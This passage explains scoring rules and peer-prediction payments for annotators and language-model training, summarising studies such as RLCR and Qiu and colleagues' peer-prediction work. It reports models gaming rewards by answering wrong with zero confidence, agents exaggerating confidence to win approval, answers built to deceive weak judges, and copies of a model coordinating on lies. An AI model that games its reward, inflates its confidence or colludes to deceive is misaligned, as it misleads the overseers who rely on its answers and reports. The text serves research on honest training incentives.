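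Comparing similar items avoids the usual problem with paying for agreement, which is that annotators can give the popular answer instead of their own judgment. If nothing distinguishes two answers in advance, each is equally likely to be the better one, so neither choice is the popular one. The proof also requires that annotators are more likely to see a pair in its true order than reversed, whatever they see of the other items. Several classical ranking models satisfy both conditions, and the annotators don't have to be equally accurate.

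Honest ranking then does more than maximize the average payment. Suppose an annotator and one peer both follow the Mallows model, in which each additional pair reversed relative to a reference ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here one half. The annotator can report her true ranking or swap her top two answers.

| Chance of scoring at least | Honest ranking | Top two swapped |
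|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 24% | 19% |
| 1 point | 62% | 56% |
| −1 point | 89% | 86% |

An honest report has a better chance than a dishonest one of reaching any given score. An annotator who prefers more money to less therefore does best by reporting honestly, however much she dislikes risk and even if she cares only about scoring high enough to be rehired. The quadratic rule does not guarantee this.

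Chen and colleagues prove this by turning a false ranking into the honest one through a series of swaps. Each swap reverses two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, which changes only the comparison between those two. Given everything about the peers' rankings except how they order that pair, the peers are at least as likely to favour the honest order by any given margin as to oppose it by the same margin. The swap therefore never lowers the chance of reaching a given score.

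The same result covers coarser reports, such as the best K answers or tiers like accept, borderline and reject. When annotators each see a different subset of items, the buyer should compare each one with a single random peer. Adding up scores from several peers who saw different pairs can make an honest annotator more likely to receive the lowest payment, even though honesty pays the most on average.

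In the example, annotators who all submit the same fixed ranking agree on everything and earn the maximum of 3 points each, while honest ones earn about 0.5. Chen and colleagues would shuffle and rephrase the answers for each annotator, so that "first, second, third" means something different to each of them. Among strategies that ignore the labels, honest ranking and its exact reversal then pay the most.

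As with essays, shuffling doesn't hide length, so annotators who rank by length also earn close to 3 points unless the rephrasing removes the differences in length. Annotators who recognize a stronger model's style have a favourite before they read, and they then earn points by agreeing on it.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on rankings generated from two of the classical models and on SUSHI, an existing dataset of people's preferences. It paid more for honest rankings than the other mechanisms they tried, and the amount varied more with the quality of the ranking. The people who gave the SUSHI rankings were not working for this payment. The closest evidence from workers who were paid for agreeing with peers comes from the candy game, where they had nothing to read and could see what the others had claimed.

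## Scoring rules as training rewards for language models

Human raters can misread or ignore a payment. A language model in training is less able to do so, because the training algorithm keeps adjusting it towards whatever earns the reward. Mistakes in the reward can therefore show up directly in the model's answers.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes many attempts at each question, and a program gives each attempt a reward based on whether its final answer matches a known correct one. The algorithm then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

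### Why this reward favours guessing

An attempt with probability p of being right earns p on average. "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds, because the curve G described earlier is here the straight line G(p) = p.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this reward and then asked it how confident it was in each answer. It was right 63% of the time on questions like those in training, but nearly all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1.

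### The wrong-answer trap

An obvious remedy is to have the model state a confidence q with each answer and reward q with a proper scoring rule. One such rule is the quadratic score, −(q − x)², where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

This fails because the model, unlike McCarthy's weatherman, can influence the event it forecasts by deliberately answering wrong. An honest attempt with probability p of being right scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 at p = 0.6 and −0.16 at p = 0.8. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 always scores 0, the highest possible score.

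Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained to answer correctly. The model's accuracy fell to zero, but its calibration was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the reward only to the part of the text that assesses and states the confidence, so that it did not train the answers, accuracy stayed at 62%.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B. When either the quadratic or the logarithmic score was the only reward, the model's accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets.

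### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' repair, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the old reward to the quadratic score:

x − (q − x)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². At a confidence of 0.8, these are 0.96 and −0.64.

The added x is worth p on average whatever confidence the model states, so q = p is still the best report. At that report the squared error costs p(1 − p) on average, and the expected reward is

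p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so a better answer always earns more. A deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, which is now the minimum for an honest report.

For the quadratic score alone, the curve G is a U, equally high at p = 0 and p = 1. Adding x tilts the U until its left end is flat, without changing its curvature. For any proper rule, the slope of G at p is the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both stated with confidence p. The slope of a convex curve never falls, so the designer needs to check only the lowest confidence. If the reward for a correct answer at that confidence is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one, a deliberate error never raises the expected reward.

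With the quadratic score, the weight on correctness must be at least 1 to keep a deliberate error from earning more than an honest attempt. If the squared error counts double, an honest attempt at a question the model would get right with probability p has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative, and so worse than a deliberate error, when p is between 0 and one half. No weight is large enough for the logarithmic score, because the slope of its expected value falls without limit as p approaches 0. With equal weights on correctness and the logarithmic score, a deliberate error earns more on every question that the model would get right less than 65% of the time.

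The repair weakens the reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the average reward if only correctness counts, but 0.0075 under RLCR. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925 under RLCR.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, including both, one or neither of the relevant ones, so that some questions were much harder than others. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level.

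They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last two columns of the table show averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
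|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all the calibration error. The second model did nearly as well, but that approach requires training and running two large models. On mathematics problems, RLCR and rewarding correctness alone gave almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%), and RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

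Calibration error alone makes the result look better than it is. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have no calibration error and a mean squared error of 0.235. The RLCR model's mean squared error was 0.21, so it was only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time.

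An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is also large, and results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated by luck, because it always states high confidence.

The calibration gain came mostly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without its analysis had an error of 0.09.

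RLCR also reduced calibration error on HotpotQA for two other small models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Which rewards avoid the trap

Tan and colleagues generalize the repair. In their version, a correct answer earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q), where f and g can be any smooth functions. They ask when the pair rewards both honest confidence and the best available answer. The pair must form a proper rule, and f must be at least as large as g at the lowest confidence. The second requirement is the same as the earlier condition on the slope of G.

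They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with rewards that meet this condition and rewards that don't. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on the easy questions of DeepMath-103K, a set of math problems. The second column gives the chance of success below which a deliberate error earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Deliberate error pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
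|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | never | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.65 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.50 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | never | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 times the logarithmic score | 0.01 | 63% | 42% | 21% | 53% |

When the squared error was doubled, accuracy fell by a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up where it is least likely to succeed. On a question it had given up on, the model could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last row shows that the logarithmic score is safe in practice if its weight is small enough, because it then rewards giving up only on questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly.

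These rewards don't always teach a model to make deliberate errors. On a third dataset, BigMath, doubling the squared error made almost no difference. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with correctness plus the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, and it reached 59.5% accuracy. In a toy task they designed to be mostly guesswork, the same reward drove accuracy to zero, while RLCR reached 34%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never tries a deliberate error may never learn that it raises the reward. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models learn to make such errors.

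### Penalties above a confidence threshold

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a different remedy for guessing in 2025. As Tan and colleagues describe it, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold. A model that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average by answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, so answering gains 0.2 on average if the model is right with probability 0.8 and loses 0.6 if that probability is 0.6.

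In this scoring rule, G is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line to 1, with a kink at the threshold.

Averaging over many thresholds turns the kinks into a smooth curve. An examiner draws t at random after the model has stated its confidence q, and counts the answer only if q exceeds t. If every threshold is equally likely, a correct answer earns q on average and a wrong answer earns q + ln(1 − q). If the examiner draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), the average rewards are 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are the rewards used in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that avoids the trap is a weighted average of these threshold rewards, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

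The weights determine where G curves, and therefore whether overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward more. For an answer that is right with probability 0.6, stating either 0.8 or 0.4 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. With equally likely thresholds, stating 0.8 lowers it by 0.077 and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models on rewards ranging from correctness alone, which doesn't penalize overconfidence, to the equal-threshold reward. The models generally became less overconfident along this range, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures. The equal-threshold reward avoids the trap, but it still lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy to 33% on the easy DeepMath questions.

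### Several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to questions where several likely answers are more useful than one, such as a diagnosis from an incomplete patient history. The model gives several different answers to a question, each with its own confidence. Its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, an answer that is right with probability p adds 2p/3 + p²/3 to the expected reward if the model reports p as its confidence, so answers that are more likely to be right still add more.

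Qwen3-8B was trained to give three answers per question on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and on short programming tasks. The table gives the calibration error of the first answer.

| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
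| Three answers, RLCR | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

On diagnosis, the three-answer model found more correct conditions per question than three separate samples from the one-answer model (0.77 against 0.65) and used less than half the text. But its first answer was right less often (43% against 55%).

On HotpotQA the three-answer model was much worse calibrated than the one-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that its three confidences added up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward penalizes this, but the model kept doing it during training, and they attributed this to too little exploration. The penalty is also small, because the reward averages the squared errors. Overstating one of three confidences by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.013, a third of the loss for a model that gives one answer.

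### Rewarding the probability of a chosen option

Some models choose from a fixed list of options without writing out a confidence, and the probability they give each option serves as its confidence. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) explain a simple reward for such models in *Narrow Decision Models* and credit it to an open-source project. The model draws option a with probability p(a) and earns x(a) − p(a), where x(a) is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong.

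The standard update in reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the logarithm of the drawn option's probability, in proportion to the reward. Option a comes up with probability p(a), and p(a) times the gradient of ln p(a) is the gradient of p(a). The average update is therefore

Σ [x(a) − p(a)] ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − x(a)]²

summed over the options. This is half the gradient of the quadratic score, so on average the model moves exactly as if the designer had trained it on that score directly.

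Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and on questions like this one the options are correct 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The average push on the probabilities is then 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and it falls to zero once the probabilities match the true frequencies. If the reward were 1 for the right option, the pushes would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 whatever the current probabilities, and the first option's probability would rise until it reached 1.

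The wrong-answer trap doesn't arise here because the score covers every option on a fixed list, so a model that puts no probability on the right option gets a low score.

When the right option is known for every training question, Antunes and colleagues train on the scoring rule itself, which has the same optimum without the noise from drawing options. The reward based on drawn options is useful when only the outcome of the chosen option becomes known. For example, an office that sends a court letter to one department learns whether that department was the right one. If it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was.

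### What effort means for a model

A human rater skips work to save time. A model has no such reason to skip work, and none of these rewards penalizes long reasoning. Effort still matters to the designer because the training algorithm compares attempts. If attempts that include a careful check get clearly higher rewards than attempts without one, training makes checking more common. The effort gain is the size of that difference in reward.

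A model's decision to check an answer before stating its confidence closely resembles a rater's decision to look at an item. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a check moves its confidence to 0.8 in two cases out of three and to 0.2 in the third. Under RLCR, checking raises the expected reward by the variance of the confidence, 0.08. Under a V-shaped rule with its tip at 0.6 and the same spread of rewards, checking raises it by 0.22. One such rule gives 2/3 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty with the threshold set to the model's own accuracy, scaled down by a third.

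The kinked rule would be a poor way to teach calibration, since confidences of 0.65 and 0.95 earn the same reward. Its tip would also have to follow the model's accuracy, which differs between questions and rises during training. And because the reward is flat below the tip, the model would earn no extra reward for raising its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 0.2 to 0.5. An equal mixture of the kinked rule and RLCR would have a gain of 0.15 and half of RLCR's penalty for a small misstatement.

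Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues test this trade-off. Tan and colleagues consider only smooth functions, which excludes any rule with a kink between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues come closer with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which has its kink at 0.5. The resulting model was as accurate as the RLCR model on HotpotQA, at 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.31. They had to obtain its confidences with a prompt that forbade it to abstain. They didn't measure whether the model checked its answers more carefully, so the comparison shows the loss in calibration from a kink but not whether the kink has any benefit.

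The RLCR results give a rough measure of how much checking helps. The RLCR model's mean squared error on HotpotQA was 0.21 with its written analysis and 0.23 without it. The analysis more than doubled the length of the text. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a kinked reward and one with a smooth reward, and compare how well each learns to check.

### When the confidence also decides something

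A developer who has trained a model to state honest confidences will want to use them, for example by letting an AI agent act alone only when its reported confidence is high enough. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that this can make the agent's total payoff improper if the agent gains from being allowed to act, because the payoff is then a proper score plus the value of approval, which depends on the report.

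In their example, the principal (the person or firm that relies on the agent) wants to approve an action if its chance of success is at least 0.4. The agent knows this chance, the score is quadratic, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in the same units as the score. If the principal approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a belief of 0.1 can report 0.4 and lose 0.3², or 0.09, in expected score, which equals the value of approval. Agents with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.4 therefore get approval for actions that the principal wants to refuse.

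The principal can fix this by raising the approval threshold to 0.7. Reporting 0.7 lowers the expected score of an agent with a belief of 0.4 by 0.09, which is what approval is worth, and lowers the score of an agent with any lower belief by more. The principal then approves exactly the actions it wants to. But every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 now reports 0.7. If beliefs are spread evenly over that range, the average belief behind these reports is 0.55, so anyone else who reads 0.7 as a probability will be misled.

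A gentler rule would approve with a probability equal to the report. Each agent would then overstate its belief by 0.045, which a reader could subtract. But this rule often approves bad actions and refuses good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule whose approval probability is linear in the report is best for the principal. Rules that perfectly separate good actions from bad ones always give some agents a reason to misreport. If approval is worth more than 0.36 to the agent, no approval threshold separates them, since an agent with a belief of 0.4 would gain by claiming certainty.

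They credit earlier work by Boutilier and others with identifying the underlying conflict between scores and decisions. They add that the principal's best rule creates this conflict.

The bar works only because the score is curved, so that an agent loses more the more it exaggerates. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the kinked scores that best reward effort would remove this curvature. Under a V-shaped score with its tip at 0.4, an agent with a belief of 0.35 loses 0.083 by reporting any number above 0.4, whether 0.41 or 0.99, so raising the bar changes nothing. The principal would have to move the tip to about 0.45 instead, but Lovén and Tarkoma assume that someone else has already set the score.

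The argument also requires that the agent benefit from approval. Damani and colleagues used their model's confidences to weight its votes among several attempts at the same question, which gave more accurate answers than a plain majority vote. This use is harmless because the result of the vote never affects the training reward. But if developers then trained the model on completed tasks, and it could complete a task only after stating a high enough confidence, the training would reward it for getting approval and so give it a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

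## Peer prediction for language models

To reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly, a developer needs questions with known answers, and many useful tasks, such as writing a long argument, have no answer key. For these tasks, developers often use another language model as a judge to grade each answer. But a judge that is weaker than the model it grades can miss the flaw in a false, well-argued answer, and training on its grades then rewards the model for sounding convincing.

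In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) replace the judge's grade with a peer prediction payment. They score an answer by how much it helps a small model predict what other models answered. The small model doesn't have to decide whether any answer is right, and the developer can check its predictions against the other models' recorded answers.

### Who answers and who predicts

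In the slides for their conference talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, but most people say 3. Someone who knows the answer can often predict that others will say 3, while someone who believes 3 will rarely predict that someone else will say 4. One could therefore rank two people by how well each predicts the other's answer. But if they are rewarded both for predicting the other person and for being hard to predict, both do best to answer at random. Having a third party make the predictions, using only the answers, solves this problem.

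The participants are the models that answer the question. They take turns as the source, whose answer earns the score, and the target. An expert, which can be much smaller than the participants, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source scores

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

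and its total is the sum over all the other participants and all the experts. The design adapts a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu for three people who answer one question.

In the two-rater example, an expert that knows the probabilities gives the target a 0.5 chance of saying "good" before seeing the source's report, and a 0.68 chance after the source says "good". The source scores 0.31 if the two reports match and −0.45 if they don't. An honest source averages 0.066, which is the mutual information between the two signals. A source that always says "good" averages −0.069, and one that always reports the opposite of what it saw averages −0.205.

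With real models, the expert first reads three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave. It then reads the new question and the source's answer, and a program calculates the probability it assigns to the target's text. Typical answers were 300 to 1,000 words long, so the score depends mostly on the written reasoning. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge grading one such model. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough guide to its capability.)

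### What the two theorems require

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share one prior, which the scoring program doesn't need as an input. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. An honest participant reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The proof has two steps. If one source reports a distorted version of its answer while the other sources report honestly, its expected score falls by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is never negative. In any other equilibrium, the expected score is the mutual information between the distorted answers, and distortion can't raise mutual information.

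The theorem also wrongly states that experts earn the most in the honest equilibrium. The proof covers only the participants. An expert earns the logarithm of each of its two predictions, so it earns most when the answers are easy to predict. In the two-rater example, it earns −1.32 on average when participants are honest, but would earn 0 if they always said "good". The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which never train the expert. It would matter to a developer who trained all the roles together, which Qiu and colleagues list as future work.

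The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each participant and each expert draws its own prior from the same population, and the program averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Let I be the largest pointwise mutual information between two answers under any of these priors, and L the largest logarithm of the ratio between two priors' probabilities for the same answer. With k possible answers, the theorem asks for at least

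(16(I + L)/ε) ln[(I + L)/ε + k/δ]

participants, and as many experts. Then, with probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest. The theorem no longer says that honesty pays more than other equilibria.

The theorem requires many participants and experts. Suppose that in the two-rater example the models' estimates of how often a report is "good" range from 42.5% to 57.5%, so that I + L is about 0.75. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires about 960 participants and 960 experts. The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε. The ε² is more plausible, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, and it raises the figure to about 28,000. If the answers are texts of up to about 1,000 characters, an example Qiu and colleagues give, k is so large that even the formula with ε requires more than a million. The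 experiments used between two and six participants and usually one expert. The condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, so their results have to be judged without it.

### The size gap between judge and judged

To measure resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues had the same model answer each question both honestly and under instructions to give a false but convincing answer. They then tested how well the scores predicted which answers were honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The peer scores became better predictors as the size gap widened, and they still worked when the participant was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

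Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. The less a juror can work out alone, the more they rely on a witness, so a false statement does more damage to the juror's predictions and lowers the witness's score more. In the two-rater example, suppose the expert already knows whether the item is good, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Then one rater's report doesn't help the expert predict the other's, so every answer scores zero on average, whether or not it is honest.

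The pattern also appeared with participants from three different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The pattern is less clear for the correctness of answers. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The consistency method is a baseline that Qiu and colleagues added.

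| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that a continuous score always correlates weakly with a yes-or-no outcome. That explains why the correlations are small, but not why some are negative. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The largest judge beat the best peer result, which came from one of the small experts. A developer would need to know which expert to use. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

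A third test measured how often the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the share rose from 67% for participants of the same size to 80% for participants with 7 billion parameters. Size is only part of the explanation, because a 3-billion Qwen expert reached only 44% on the 7-billion participants, which is worse than chance, and a 7-billion expert reached 81% on participants a fifth of its size.

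The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varies by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ more outside the sciences.

### Training on the scores

In the training experiment by Qiu and colleagues, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers first damaged an 8B model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used direct preference optimization to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer score. This method makes the high-scoring answer more probable relative to the other, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training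 on a judge's grades recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores withstand optimization pressure. But the test was mild. The training answers came from a fixed set, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones exploit the expert, and three of the four participants were honest. The same training also barely changed undamaged models, so the scores may restore what a model already knew without teaching it anything new. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

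### Other ways to learn from peers

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answer a math question in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. For each earlier model, r is how much its own answer raises the model's log probability of the reference. The model then trains on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), which is 0.27 when r is 3 and 0.73 when r is −3. After five rounds, accuracy had risen by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks.

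The direction of the weights is odd. Training a model on an answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, so this rule most strongly reinforces the answers that did least to predict the reference, whereas a peer prediction payment would most reward those that did most. The method beat ordinary self-training and training on majority votes, but no comparison removes only the weights, so the gains may come from letting the models read one another's answers. The models also trained on the test questions, without their answers.

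*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement between models to choose among answers, with no training. One strong model attempted each question 12 times. On all seven benchmarks, choosing the attempt that agreed best with other models' answers was more accurate than relying on the strong model's own consistency, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Agreement can therefore be good evidence of correctness, but the paper attributes the method's success to the models making different errors, and finds that shared errors limit it.

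### Which payments lead learners to the truth

The theorems describe equilibria, but a training algorithm only makes behavior that has earned more reward more common. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) study which strategies two agents that learn this way end up using when they answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and receive a peer prediction payment after each one.

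Economists often assume that learners have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do as well on average as if they had followed the best single strategy throughout. This assumption is too weak to ensure that they learn to report their signals. For any payment that depends on a fixed number of recent questions, Feng and colleagues construct two no-regret learners who never settle on doing so.

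They get a better result for learners who choose among the four strategies in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof (reporting honestly, reporting the opposite, always saying "yes" and always saying "no") based on what each would have earned so far. They also use Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, except that the deduction compares the learner's report with the peer's report on the previous question.

Always saying "yes" earns a total between −1 and 1 however long the series lasts, because each time the peer says "yes", the learner gains 1 on that question and loses 1 on the next. The totals for reporting the signal and reporting the opposite always add up to zero. If the peer in the two-rater example is honest, the learner earns an average of 0.18 per question by being honest too. After 100 questions, the total for honesty is about 18 higher than the totals for the constant answers and 36 higher than the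 total for reporting the opposite. A learner who picks strategies with probability proportional to e raised to their totals is by then almost always honest, which strengthens the peer's incentive to be honest.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with positively correlated signals, either both learners end up reporting honestly or both end up reporting the opposite of their signals. The payment does not favour the honest outcome. In the two-rater example, where both signals are equally common, learners who begin with no preference end up reporting the opposite exactly half the time.

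The published proof had a gap. A revised version closes it by also requiring that learners abandon a losing strategy quickly enough as it falls behind. Without this condition, the probability of the common strategy still tends to 1, but the learners might keep making stray choices forever. According to the revision, the simulations don't verify the theorem, because the program drew signals from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions.

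It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The theorem covers two learners, two possible signals and one payment, and it assumes each learner finds out what all four strategies would have earned. A model in training usually receives a reward only for the answers it wrote, and Qiu and colleagues use a logarithmic score rather than the payment in the theorem. But a model begins training with habits, and if those are mostly honest, the process that pushes both learners further in the direction they already lean should favour honesty. Feng and colleagues leave learning with more than two signals as an open problem.

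### When models share their mistakes

Peer prediction rewards whatever the participants have in common, which for language models includes mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Such agreement was substantially more common between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate.

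Model judges also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different companies, so mixing models from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a greater loss of independent evidence in its title, which would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44 by the usual formula.

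Suppose the raters in the two-rater example are still right 80% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.21. They now agree 74.7% of the time instead of 68%, and an honest rater's average score nearly doubles, from 0.066 to 0.128. With independent errors, both raters would need 85% accuracy to score as high. A training algorithm that rewards agreement can therefore increase two models' scores by making their mistakes more alike, which may be easier than making them less frequent.

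The effect is worse with a strong expert. If the expert already knows whether the item is good, it learns almost nothing from a right answer, but a wrong answer is evidence that the other rater may have made the same mistake. At a correlation of 0.21, wrong answers then earn 0.075 on average and right ones 0.006. This may be part of why the larger experts' scores were negatively related to correctness, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test it.

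A model earns nothing for reporting information that is unrelated to the other participants' information. Qiu and colleagues admit this in their slides and propose using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one with a piece of information. They call this a heuristic.

The correlation between models' errors is well established, but the claim that training on peer scores would amplify it has not been tested. Testing it would require researchers to keep training models on peer scores while tracking both the models' accuracy and the correlation of their errors.

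### When copies agree to lie

Without outside knowledge, no payment can distinguish honest answers from answers that everyone has relabeled in the same way, so copies of one model could in principle learn to give reversed answers. This has been proved for Feng and colleagues' simple learners, but no one seems to have reported it emerging in language models. The nearest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues' tests with several participants that were instructed to deceive and had not learned to collude.

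These tests used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, of which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored lower than honesty when one copy was deceptive and higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher with two deceptive copies, and the results were mixed with three. With the smaller expert, a participant that switched from honesty to deception on its own would generally have scored lower, however many of the others were deceptive. That fits the theorem, which protects against a single dishonest participant but does not cover groups.

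Coordinating on a lie is harder for open questions than for yes-or-no ones. If a question has ten equally plausible wrong answers, liars who choose independently match only one time in ten. Copies of a single model are likely to match more often, because they tend to favor the same wrong answers. They could also raise their scores through shared habits of style unrelated to the truth, as human raters could by reporting essay length. Showing the expert three of the target's earlier answers reduces this advantage, since the expert can learn the target's style from them instead of from the source.

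Qiu and colleagues propose adding human participants to make collusion harder, a remedy they again call a heuristic. Developers have a stronger defence against a complete reversal, because a few questions with known answers would expose it. They need such questions anyway to choose the expert.
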